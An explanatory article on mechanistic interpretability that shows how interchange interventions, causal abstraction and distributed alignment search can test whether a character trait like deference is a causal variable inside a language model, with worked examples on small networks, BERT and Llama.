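# Testing whether a character trait is a causal variable inside a language model, using interchange interventions

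## What does it mean for a trait to be a variable inside a network?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. People often describe these models with words for human character, such as "deferential" or "blunt". Usually the words only summarise behaviour. For example, a model might be called deferential because it gives way to users on matters of both fact and taste. A stronger claim is that deference is a quantity that the network computes from its input, holds in its internal state and uses whenever it produces one of the behaviours the word covers. A trait variable is a hypothesized internal quantity of this kind, whose value represents the level of a character trait and influences many behaviours.

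Interchange interventions can test the stronger claim. In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input but replace part of its internal state with the state that part had on another input. If deference is a trait variable, swapping the part that carries it should change all the behaviours at once, just as a change in deference would. The idea takes its notion of cause from the philosophy of science and its notion of a trait from psychometrics, the theory of psychological testing.

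### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Each layer then computes a new vector from the token's current one and adds the two together. The running total at a token's position is called the residual stream. In each layer, the attention mechanism brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and another part processes each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

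Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a particular input. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay the same whatever the user types. The network therefore uses the same weights for an instruction to be agreeable as for an instruction to be stubborn, but computes different activations. A trait variable that changes with the prompt must therefore be in the activations, probably as a pattern across many numbers.

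Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so information from an early layer can remain available to all later layers. A network can therefore retain an accurate record of the words in its prompt without having computed anything from them that could be called a trait.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, which can take different values, and mechanisms, each of which determines the value of one variable from the values of its direct causes. Intervening on a variable means setting its value directly, overriding its mechanism, and letting the effects follow. For example, a falling barometer needle and rain tend to occur together because a drop in air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down does not cause rain.

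Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, use this interventionist view of causation as the starting point for research on the internal workings of language models. They adopt the definition that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability distribution, while all other variables stay fixed. Neuroscientists approximate such interventions by stimulating a brain area or controlling modified neurons with light. In an artificial network, the experimenter can overwrite any activation and compute the exact effects.

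We can list every arithmetic operation a network performs, and that list is a complete causal model of the network. But as Millière and Buckner point out, it is useless as an explanation. The interesting claim is that a far smaller causal model, with a variable for deference, is also true of the network.

### Traits as common causes

Psychologists have long had a small model of this sort. It goes back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904, and in its simplest form it gives a person's answer to item j of a questionnaire as

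x_j = λ_j θ + ε_j

Here θ is the person's position on an unobserved, or latent, variable. The loading λ_j is how strongly item j depends on θ, and ε_j is everything specific to that item. If the ε terms are independent of θ and of one another, items i and j vary together only through θ, and their covariance equals λ_i λ_j times the variance of θ. Among people with the same θ, the items are then unassociated, a condition psychometricians call local independence.

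In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden use dominance to illustrate a common-cause model, in which one latent variable produces the correlations among many answers or acts. Dominant people tend to agree both that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others, because their dominance leads to both answers. Socioeconomic status, by contrast, is a summary of income, education and neighbourhood and need not exist apart from them, so a rise in salary raises a person's status. Anyone who explains an act by a trait assumes, perhaps without noticing, that the trait is a cause like dominance rather than a summary like status.

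Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden built a theory of testing on the causal reading in *The concept of validity* (2004). They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the outcomes of the measurement. Correlations among scores can be evidence for these two conditions but cannot replace them.

Two examples in Borsboom and colleagues' article on latent variables show how weak that evidence can be. If people toss several coins and record the results as answers to test items, the data fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model in educational testing, perfectly, even though nobody has a coin-tossing ability. And a model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model that sorts people into six types, so the covariances behind the "Big Five" personality factors would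 fit a "Big Six" typology equally well.

A trait that explains differences between people also need not be a cause within each person. Differences in intelligence may explain why Einstein scores higher than his neighbour, even if intelligence is not a step in the process by which Einstein completes a number series. Borsboom and colleagues cite simulations in which a model with one or two factors fitted the population excellently, although individuals followed quite different latent structures, one with a single factor, another with two, and so on. The standard measurement model also treats a person's position on the trait as a constant, and a constant cannot cause anything that varies. Likewise, if a network were equally deferential on every input, a swap between two inputs would transfer no difference in deference.

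Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 human questionnaires to 50 language models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the questionnaire scores. Of the 45 scores, 32 had an absolute correlation with it above 0.5. In a human sample, such a component would look like a very broad trait. Plisiecki and colleagues interpret it more cautiously, as reflecting partly how readily a model claims inner experience and partly how socially desirable an answer is. Whatever the correct interpretation, the component describes how the 50 models differ from one another, and it could do so even if no two of them were organised alike inside.

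The common cause may not be a psychological attribute. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the factors researchers extract from benchmark scores across models are often proxies for model size. Size influences the scores, but it is a design parameter rather than a value that the network computes from a prompt.

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies the causal theory of validity to language models and concludes that good psychometric statistics do not show what a score refers to in the model, or whether it refers to anything there. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks the causal theory asks for too much. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning or morality as an internal attribute, beyond behaving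 in certain ways, and that research on the insides of networks has so far mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as recalling the location of Paris or doing addition. He prefers to define a capability by its relations to other capabilities and to tasks, and to check whether the scores correlate as those relations imply.

This may well be enough for describing and comparing models, but it doesn't help us tell whether a trait is a variable inside a network, since networks with quite different internals can satisfy the same web of correlations. Part of Freiesleben's complaint can be answered. Possessing deference as an internal attribute could mean that some part of the network's activations takes different values on different prompts, and that the deferential behaviours depend on it. This claim isn't obscure, though it may turn out to be false of every network.

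### Three networks that behave alike

Suppose every prompt begins with a line that asks the assistant either to go along with the user or to stand by its own judgement, with each version used in half of the prompts. Three tests follow. In the first, the user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the assistant can agree or correct the error. In the second, the user objects to a correct answer, and the assistant can withdraw it or keep it. The third is a questionnaire item about going along with what others want. On each test, the assistant's response matches the opening line nine times out of ten, and the mismatches are independent of one another.

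Any two of the tests then correlate at 0.64. A single factor with a loading of 0.8 on each test explains these correlations exactly (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). Among prompts with the same opening line, the tests are uncorrelated, as local independence requires. By the usual standards, the assistant has a trait of deference, and the questionnaire item measures it rather well. At least three kinds of network would produce these results.

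The trait-variable hypothesis is that the network computes one level of deference from the opening line and uses it in all three tests. If p is the opening line and q_i is the question in test i, then under this hypothesis the network first computes T = t(p), and its behaviour in test i is some function f_i(T, q_i). The opening line affects behaviour only through T, so any other wording that led to the same T would have the same effects.

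Or the network may compute several quantities, T_1 = t_1(p), T_2 = t_2(p) and T_3 = t_3(p), and use each in only one test. One might be "do not correct the user's facts" and another "give up a position under pressure". They agree because the same opening line sets all of them, or because training happened to reward them together. Nothing inside the network connects them, so further training could remove one and leave the others.

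Under the last hypothesis, the network doesn't compute a level of deference or otherwise represent what sort of assistant the prompt calls for. It keeps the words of the opening line in its activations, as it does the rest of the text, and computes its behaviour in each test directly from those words, as g_i(p, q_i).

A larger sample would not distinguish these networks, because they assign the same probabilities to the same answers on every prompt of this kind. The factor analysis has found a real common cause, but that cause could be the opening line of the prompt, which is there however the network works.

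Testing new kinds of prompt can change how likely a single shared variable seems. It would seem less likely if some rewording made the assistant agree about Sydney while it kept defending its own answers. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) similarly varied prompts for 13 small open-weight models on two personality questionnaires. They crossed five personas with five equivalent wordings of each of four components: the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the symbols for the answer options. For a substantial share of items, changes that preserved the meaning accounted for more of the explained variation in the answers than the choice of persona did.

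Such results are consistent with a network that responds to the wording of the prompt, but also with one that has a trait variable and translates it badly into a choice between "A" and "B". In the second case, the format effects would arise downstream of the trait, and behaviour alone cannot distinguish this from the first case.

### Decodable and used

Researchers can then look inside the network with probes, simple classifiers that learn to predict some property of the input from the activations. A probe for deference would learn to predict which opening line the prompt contained from the residual stream, and with enough examples it would probably succeed.

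The probe would succeed in all three networks. It could use the shared level of deference where there is one, any of the separate quantities where there are several, or the record of the words. High accuracy shows that the information is decodable, meaning that a suitable procedure can recover it from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word, let alone understand it.

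A toy calculation illustrates the same point. Let a and b be two numbers in the residual stream, both 1 after the deferential opening and 0 after the firm one, and let the tendency to agree with the user be 3a + 0b. A probe on b predicts this tendency perfectly, but only overwriting a changes it. Observation alone can't reveal this difference, because a and b are always equal unless someone intervenes on one of them.

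Nobody can set a human subject's trait to a new value with this precision. In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom imagines an experimenter who could shift a Mr. Brown's attitude towards the United Nations just enough to move his probability of a favourable answer from 0.90 to 0.92. Borsboom writes that such control would be the strongest possible evidence that the test is valid. He does not require it for measurement, since some attributes may be measurable but impossible to manipulate.

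This experiment is easier to run on a network than on Mr. Brown. The experimenter can run the network on a prompt with the firm opening and replace the values in one part of its state with those the same part had under the deferential opening. If that part holds a shared level of deference, the answer about Sydney, the response to the objection and the questionnaire answer should all become more deferential. If it holds one of several separate quantities, only one of the three should change. A network that stores only the words of the opening will still change to the extent that the swap carries those words across, so a serious test also needs prompts that call for deference in quite different terms. A swap can therefore test whether the network's state has a part that, when it alone takes its value from another input, changes every behaviour the trait covers as the new level of the trait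 requires and leaves everything else as it was.

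## How does swapping activations between two inputs test a causal model?

Overwriting almost any large part of a network's activations will change some of its answers, so a change alone is weak evidence of what that part holds. A swap tests a hypothesis only if the researcher has worked out beforehand which answer the hypothesis implies for that swap. The researcher derives this prediction from a small causal model, called the high-level model. It specifies which variables the network is supposed to compute and how they determine the answer.

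### One swap, step by step

A Stanford AI Lab introduction to the method uses the example of a network that takes in three numbers and outputs their sum. The network makes no mistakes, but it could be adding the numbers in several ways. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get S, keeps the third in a separate state w, and then computes S + w. A researcher suspects that a hidden neuron, L, holds S.

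An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, uses a base input, here [1, 3, 5], and a source input, here [4, 5, 6]. The researcher runs the network on the source input and stores the value of L, then runs the network on the base input but overwrites L with the stored value. The other neurons in that layer keep their values from the base input, and the later layers compute from this mixture.

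The researcher then makes the same swap in the high-level model. On the source input, S is 4 + 5 = 9. On the base input, S is 4 and w is 5. Setting S to 9 and keeping w at 5 gives 14, the counterfactual prediction. This differs from the correct answers to the base input (9) and the source input (15). If the network outputs 14, the researcher has some evidence that L holds S. An output of 9 would suggest that L has no influence on the answer, and an output of 15 would suggest that the swap transferred the third number as well as the first two.

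In the deference test with the two opening lines, the source input might likewise contain a different question from the base input. If the swap transfers only the level of deference, the assistant should agree about Sydney rather than answer the question in the source input.

### Alignments and causal abstraction

The comparison assumes that overwriting L in the network is the same swap as setting S in the high-level model. An alignment, as defined in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023), makes this assumption explicit. It pairs each high-level variable X with a set Π_X of low-level variables, such as neurons, and a function τ_X that translates their values into a value of X. For inputs and outputs, the translation follows from how people use the network. If a network answers True whenever its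 output is above 0, τ translates every positive output into True. For intermediate variables, the researcher has to propose a correspondence and test it.

The alignment need not include every neuron. The definition in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) includes a remainder, a set of low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model. A high-level model with a single variable for deference can therefore be true of a network that also computes many other things.

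Let N be the network, H the high-level model and x an input, and let I ← i be an intervention that sets some of the network's internal variables I to the values i. H is a constructive causal abstraction of N under the alignment if

τ(N_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

To compute the left side of the equation, the researcher intervenes in the network, runs it, and translates the resulting state into high-level terms. To compute the right side, the researcher first translates the input and the intervention, then runs the high-level model with the translated intervention. The two results must be equal. In the adder, the left side is the network's output after the change to L, and the right side is 14.

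The 2023 definition requires this for every input and every low-level intervention. The later version in *Causal Abstraction* requires it only for interventions that have a counterpart in the high-level model. This is more realistic, because most ways of overwriting a few neurons don't correspond to any change in S or in deference. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, extend the requirement to any kind of query that can be put to two models, including interventions, and call it "the fundamental rule of abstraction".

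Geiger and colleagues give the example of a computer, which can be described as hardware operating on bits of memory or, at a higher level, as a machine running assembly code. A programmer can change a number in the assembly-level description and follow the instructions from there, while an engineer flips the corresponding bits, lets the circuits run and reads the memory back as numbers. If the higher-level description is accurate, they get the same numbers.

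### Interchange intervention accuracy

Researchers can rarely check the equation for every intervention. They usually check it for a collection of swaps, and compare only the final answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's answer equals the counterfactual prediction. For a high-level variable X, aligned with a site Z in the network, and a set D of pairs of a base input b and a source input s, the formula is

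IIA = (1/|D|) Σ_{(b,s) ∈ D} 1[ τ(N_{Z←Z(s)}(b)) = H_{X←X(s)}(b) ]

Z(s) is the state of the site when the network runs on the source input, and X(s) is the value of the variable when the high-level model runs on the translated source input. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. The criterion for agreement depends on the task, as *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating variables in networks, states in its definition.

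If base and source are the same input, the swap replaces a value with itself and changes nothing in the network or the high-level model. The bracket then checks only whether the network's ordinary answer is right, so IIA over such pairs equals ordinary accuracy. The three networks in the Sydney example behave alike on every prompt, so they would get the same score on these pairs. Their scores can differ only on pairs where the base and source inputs are different.

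To compute the score, the researcher has to specify where the variable is in the network, but does not have to know in advance which numbers stand for which of its values. For example, the researcher can get the several thousand activations for a high level of deference by running the network on a source input that calls for deference.

In a small network, the check can be exhaustive. Geiger and colleagues built one by hand for a task with four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Their high-level model has one variable for whether each pair matches, and the alignment assigns four neurons to each variable. In one example, the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, so the correct answer is False. The source input begins with a square and a pentagon, which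 do not match. Replacing the base activations of the first pair's neurons with those from the source should make both pairs count as unequal and change the answer to True, and it does.

There are 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of a base and a source for swapping one variable, and 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources for swapping both. The network agrees with the high-level model on all of them, which verifies that the high-level model is a causal abstraction of this network.

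A language model has too many possible prompts to test them all, so a claim that it implements a causal model covers only a chosen set of input pairs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which examines how a Llama model reasons about cyclic concepts, defines causal abstraction relative to a dataset of such pairs. It defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of those pairs for which the language model's output after the swap matches the causal model's output after the corresponding swap. Whether the result extends to other prompts depends on how well the dataset represents them.

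IIA is also a weaker check than the constructive abstraction equation it comes from, which requires the translated values of all the high-level variables to match after an intervention. IIA compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises IIA because it reflects the high-level model's variables, mechanisms and causal graph only through the output they produce. Two high-level models that predict the same answers after every swap will get the same score, even if the variable is named "deference" in one and "reluctance to contradict" in the other.

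### A network that answers correctly and fails

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difference between correct behaviour and correct structure with a tiny network for logical AND in their paper on finding alignments. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons contain the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

h_1 = cos(20°) x_1 − sin(20°) x_2 ≈ 0.94 x_1 − 0.34 x_2

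h_2 = sin(20°) x_1 + cos(20°) x_2 ≈ 0.34 x_1 + 0.94 x_2

The output is h_1 + h_2 − 1.8, and the network's answer is True if the output is above 0. It gets all four inputs right:

| Input | h_1 | h_2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

In the high-level model, the variable V_1 copies the first input, the variable V_2 copies the second, and the answer is True if both variables are True. The obvious alignment pairs V_1 with the first neuron and V_2 with the second.

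With [0, 1] as the base input and [1, 1] as the source input, swapping V_1 in the high-level model changes it from False to True. V_2 remains True, so the prediction is True. In the network, the swap replaces −0.34 with 0.60 in the first neuron and leaves the second at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is False. This counterexample alone shows that the high-level model is not a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment.

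The cause is that the swap transfers only the part of the first input's effect that passes through the first neuron. Changing the first input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1.28, with 0.94 coming through the first neuron and 0.34 through the second. The output after the swap is therefore 0.34 lower than it would be on the input [1, 1], where the margin is only 0.08.

Most swaps of the first neuron do not expose the problem. When the high-level model predicts True, the output after the swap is about 0.08 + 0.34(b_1 − s_2), where b_1 is the first number of the base input and s_2 the second number of the source input. It falls below 0 only if b_1 is 0 and s_2 is 1, which is the pair above. When the model predicts False, the output never rises above −0.5. The network therefore agrees with the high-level model on 15 of the 16 possible pairs, an IIA of about 94%. A researcher who drew ten pairs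 at random, with replacement, would miss the failure slightly more than half the time. (What such near-perfect scores mean is a separate question, which arises for every real network.)

A probe would not reveal the problem either. The first neuron is at least 0.60 when the first input is 1 and at most 0 when it is 0, so a threshold of 0.3 recovers the first input perfectly. Unlike the unused number b in the earlier toy calculation, this neuron does affect the answer. But it does not correspond exactly to the first input, because part of that input's effect runs through the other neuron, and part of this neuron's value comes from the other input. Rotating the two axes fixes the failure, so it is evidence against this neuron-by-neuron alignment rather than against the high-level model.

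### Why the values must come from real inputs

A researcher can also overwrite an activation with a number they pick, without using a source input. Geiger and colleagues do this when they introduce the general idea of an intervention. They run the AND network on [0, 1], set the first neuron to 1.34 and get an output of 0.48, which counts as True. The high-level model also gives True when V_1 becomes True, but the swap from [1, 1] failed to produce that answer.

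This should not count as a success for the alignment. No input gives the first neuron a value above 0.94. When the second neuron is at 0.94, any value above 0.86 in the first pushes the output above 0, and any lower value keeps it below 0. A researcher who can choose the value can therefore get either output, and learns only that the first neuron has a positive weight in the sum.

An interchange intervention removes this freedom. The source input determines both the number that goes into the network and what that number should mean, since the high-level model assigns the variable a value on the same input. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define the translation τ for intermediate variables this way. If an input puts the site in state z, τ translates z into the high-level variable's value on that input. τ is undefined for states that no input produces. A value of 1.34 in the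 first neuron therefore has no translation, and the abstraction equation makes no prediction about it.

Steering gives no such guarantee. It adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, and the experimenter can choose a large multiple. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiply feature values by as much as 15.

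Interchange interventions can also have this problem. The network has produced each swapped-in value before, but the combination of source and base values may be new. In the AND network, the failed swap created the state (0.60, 0.94), which appears in no row of the table. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example in which all the natural states for some class of inputs lie within a disc of radius r. If the source state is (r, 0) and the base state is (0, r), measured from the centre, copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (r, r). This state is about 1.41r from the centre, so it lies outside the disc. They show that patching enough pairs coordinate by coordinate must produce a state outside the region of natural states, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

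They also measured the effect in practice for interchange interventions in learned subspaces and two other common methods. In each case, the altered states differed from natural ones by more than natural states differ among themselves. This does not by itself invalidate a result. Later layers may ignore the difference, and some novelty is hard to avoid because the point of a swap is to separate quantities that normally change together. The argument for using real inputs is therefore strong for the value at the site but weaker for the network's overall state.

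Building the translation from real inputs can also fail. Suppose another AND network has a hidden neuron that is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and a researcher aligns this neuron with V_1, the copy of the first input. The neuron is 0 on both [0, 1], where V_1 is False, and [1, 0], where V_1 is True. The function τ would have to map 0 to both False and True, so no such function exists for this variable. Geiger and colleagues note that the abstraction relation then does not hold for the alignment.

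Swaps also reveal the conflict. With [1, 1] as the base input, the high-level model predicts False when V_1 comes from [0, 1] and True when it comes from [1, 0]. But the researcher copies a 0 into the neuron both times, so the network must give the same answer, and one of the predictions must be wrong.

A site cannot carry the level of deference if two prompts that call for different levels leave it in the same state. In a typical language model, this rules out every token position before the prompts first differ, because attention brings in information only from earlier positions. At later positions, two prompts almost never produce exactly the same state, because each state consists of several thousand numbers. A researcher can therefore nearly always define some mapping from states to levels of deference, and needs the swaps to test whether the network's behaviour is consistent with that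 mapping.

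## How is the part of the activations that carries a variable found?

In the AND network, swapping the first neuron failed on one pair because the first input also affects the output through the second neuron. The remedy is to swap a combination of the two neurons. Turning the axes by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates for the hidden state:

y_1 = cos(20°) h_1 + sin(20°) h_2 ≈ 0.94 h_1 + 0.34 h_2

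y_2 = −sin(20°) h_1 + cos(20°) h_2 ≈ −0.34 h_1 + 0.94 h_2

This undoes the rotation that the network's weights applied to the inputs, so y_1 equals x_1 and y_2 equals x_2 on every input.

The swap that failed earlier, with [0, 1] as the base input and [1, 1] as the source input, works in the new coordinates. The base state is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 1), so copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1). Turning the axes back gives 0.60 and 1.28 for the two neurons, so the output is 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08. The answer is True, as the high-level model predicts.

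The swap changed both neurons. The second rose from 0.94 to 1.28, which supplies the 0.34 that was missing. The new state is natural, since the network produces it on the input [1, 1]. In all 16 pairs, the swap puts the network in the state it would have if the first number came from the source and the second from the base, so IIA rises from about 94% to 100%.

A variable may therefore lie along a direction in activation space, here (0.94, 0.34), rather than in any one neuron. Geiger and colleagues trace this idea to neural network research of the 1980s, in which Smolensky and others argued that one neuron can play a part in several concepts. Some variables may need more than one direction, and these directions together span a subspace. If a language model has a variable for deference, that variable could lie in a subspace to which thousands of neurons each contribute a little.

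### Learning the rotation

We can read the right angle off the weights of the AND network, but nobody can read the right directions off the weights of a language model. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a set of numbers to reduce an error.

The researcher first chooses a high-level model, a site with n activations, and the number of dimensions for each high-level variable. DAS then learns an orthogonal matrix R, whose n rows are perpendicular vectors of length one. Multiplying the site's activation vector h by R gives its coordinates along these vectors, and multiplying those coordinates by R⁻¹ restores h exactly. The network's behaviour therefore stays the same unless the coordinates are changed before they are multiplied by R⁻¹.

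In between comes the swap. The researcher divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, with one block for each of the m high-level variables and block 0 for everything else. If variable j takes its value from source input s_j, the new state of the site is

h_new = R⁻¹ ( P_0 R h(b) + P_1 R h(s_1) + … + P_m R h(s_m) )

where h(b) is the state on the base input and P_j keeps the coordinates in block j and sets the rest to zero. With a single variable, this simplifies to a form that *Arithmetic in the Wild* uses:

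h_new = h(b) + Q Qᵀ ( h(s) − h(b) )

The columns of Q are the k directions in the variable's block. The swap takes the difference between the source and base states, keeps the part in the subspace spanned by those directions, and adds it to the base state. Unlike in steering, the two inputs determine how much the swap adds.

To learn R, DAS makes many such swaps and compares the network's output with the counterfactual prediction. For one variable X, the loss is

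L(R) = − Σ log p_R( H_{X←X(s)}(b) )

where the sum runs over the training pairs and p_R is the probability that the network gives to the counterfactual prediction after the swap. This is the cross-entropy loss, and it is small when the network gives the predicted answers high probability. Gradient descent changes only R. The network's weights and the high-level model stay fixed, so DAS looks for a variable in the network as it is and does not train the network to have one.

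The AND network shows why DAS uses this loss instead of maximising IIA directly. There, DAS only has to learn the angle of the first axis. On the pair that failed, the output after the swap is −0.26 at 0 degrees, −0.06 at 10 degrees and 0.08 at 20 degrees. IIA is the same at 0 and 10 degrees because the answer is wrong at both. But if a higher output means a higher probability of True, the loss on this pair falls as the angle increases from 0 to 20 degrees, so gradient descent can follow it.

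In this network, however, any angle between about 14 and 23 degrees gets all 16 pairs right, so a perfect IIA determines the direction only roughly, even in two dimensions.

### What the researcher still has to choose

DAS doesn't learn the layer, the token position or the number of dimensions, so researchers usually run it separately for many combinations and compare the scores. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate swap at every layer and at each position in its sentence templates, using a single direction each time. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) allowed 512 dimensions for each of two variables.

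The number of dimensions in the subspace affects what a score means. If the subspace has as many dimensions as the site, the swap copies the entire source state, which is whole-state patching, and there is no subspace to learn. A smaller subspace transfers less of the source, so a high score gives more information about where the variable is. A large space also gives the search more directions to choose from, and DAS can raise IIA even in a sufficiently wide network with random weights.

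For the same reason, a comparison between high-level models needs to give each one the same total number of dimensions. Sasaki and colleagues studied how language models decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is longer. One hypothesis was that the model converts both quantities to a common scale. Another was that it combines two cues, the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. They gave every hypothesis 1,024 dimensions in total, however many variables it had. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the two-cue hypothesis had the highest IIA at every layer they reported, although the alternatives also scored above chance.

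The choice of input pairs also matters, because a swap that does nothing counts as a success when the counterfactual prediction matches the network's ordinary answer to the base input. Sasaki and colleagues therefore balanced their pairs so that the predicted answer changed in half of them, which puts chance at 0.5.

Finally, the researcher should compute IIA on pairs held out from training. A full rotation of 512 activations contains about 262,000 numbers, enough to fit peculiarities of a small training set. Learning only the directions of the subspace requires far fewer, such as 1,024 numbers for two directions. If the researcher also uses the held-out pairs to pick the best layer or number of dimensions, the winning score will be somewhat too high, and the researcher will need a third set of pairs to correct it.

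A later version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns the number of dimensions together with the rotation. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, describe how it works. Each rotated coordinate gets a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source. For coordinate i and a block between the boundaries c_1 and c_2, the weight is

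σ((i − c_1)/β) · σ((c_2 − i)/β)

where σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Suppose the block runs from 0 to 8. With the temperature β at 1, coordinate 6 has a weight of about 0.88 and coordinate 10 a weight of about 0.12, so gradient descent can move the boundary a little and see the loss change. Lowering β towards zero during training pushes every weight to 0 or 1, and the result is an ordinary swap with a definite number of dimensions. The search over layers remains. Trinley and colleagues trained at every second layer in models with up to 13 billion parameters, but considered this computationally infeasible for models with 32 to 72 billion.

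### The two founding experiments

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a task like the one with four shapes, where the answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. This time they didn't build the network by hand but trained it on 1.92 million examples, with random vectors as the objects. The network had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons, and after training it answered perfectly on new objects.

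They compared three high-level models. One computes whether each pair matches, another computes this only for the left pair, and the last stores the identity of the first object and leaves all the work to the final step. All three give the right answer to every input, but they differ in their best IIA in the first layer:

| High-level model | DAS | Brute-force search over neurons | Nearest neuron alignment |
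|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs match or not | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left pair matches or not | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Chance is about 0.50. The perfect score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight dimensions for each pair, so the two subspaces together filled the layer. With two dimensions for each pair, IIA was still 0.97. In the second layer, the best score for this causal model was 0.57, presumably because the network had largely combined the two comparisons into an answer by then.

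Learned directions do have an advantage over neurons, but the table doesn't measure it exactly because the brute-force search covered only groups of adjacent neurons. That search evidently missed better groups, since the nearest neuron alignment, which replaces each learned direction with the neuron it most resembles, scored 0.73. Testing all of the about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32 would take 19 years at roughly a second per choice, while DAS took 502 seconds.

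The other experiment used BERT, a language model with 12 layers and 768 activations per position. The task was to judge whether one sentence entails another that differs from it by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing instruments" entails "not playing sitars". After further training, BERT answered every example correctly.

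The high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. Geiger and colleagues searched at the position of a special token whose final state BERT uses for classification. In layer 9, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA was 1.00, compared with 0.51 for the nearest neuron alignment. By this measure, BERT has a variable for entailment between words, as the smaller network has one for whether a pair matches.

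The published tables give the best of three runs on training data, which inflates both results. Overfitting is a small risk in the first experiment, where DAS learned at most about a thousand numbers from 640,000 examples. Held-out scores matter much more for BERT, where DAS learned a rotation with 590,000 numbers from between 10,000 and 24,000 examples.

### Looking inside a subspace

A perfect score for entailment has two possible explanations. The subspace might contain the relation itself, as a single yes or no, or it might contain the two words, with later layers computing the relation. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so both explanations lead to the same answer after every swap of the entire subspace. BERT's scores already gave some reason to doubt the first explanation, since a rival high-level model that stored only the identity of one word scored 0.96 in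 the same layer.

To distinguish between the explanations, Geiger and colleagues learned a second rotation inside the subspace while keeping the first fixed. They trained the second rotation to find a part within half of the subspace's dimensions that carries only one word, using the training pairs and counterfactual predictions for the identity of a word.

An interchange intervention can distinguish a subspace that stores the relation between two words from one that stores a word itself. Suppose the base input has the words "animal" and "organism" and the source input has "poodle" and "dog", both without negation. The first word entails the second in both inputs, so a subspace that stored only this relation would have the same value for both, and swapping it could not change the answer. If the subspace instead stores the second word, the swap replaces "organism" with "dog", and the answer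 should change because not every animal is a dog.

In BERT, these smaller swaps had an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the supposed entailment variable was almost entirely a record of two words. In the smaller network, the same test for the identity of the first object inside the subspace for the left pair scored 0.50 to 0.51, no better than chance. Geiger and colleagues conclude that this network does compute an abstract relation of sameness. This negative result is weaker evidence than the positive result in BERT, because the search could have missed an identity that the network stores in a form no rotation can isolate. But it agrees with the chance-level scores for identity in the layer as a whole.

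A subspace for deference could likewise consist of the words of the opening line, and the main IIA score would not reveal it.

### DAS on a larger language model

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar ones about weekdays, hours and plain addition. The high-level model has variables for the starting month, the offset and the resulting month. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, which is two months after October.

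The researchers began with whole-state patching, which takes little compute because it involves no training. For weekdays, it showed that the offset reaches the last token position at about layer 15 and that the answer appears there after about layer 18. It could not isolate the starting day at that position, because the offset is already there when the day arrives and copying the whole state transfers both.

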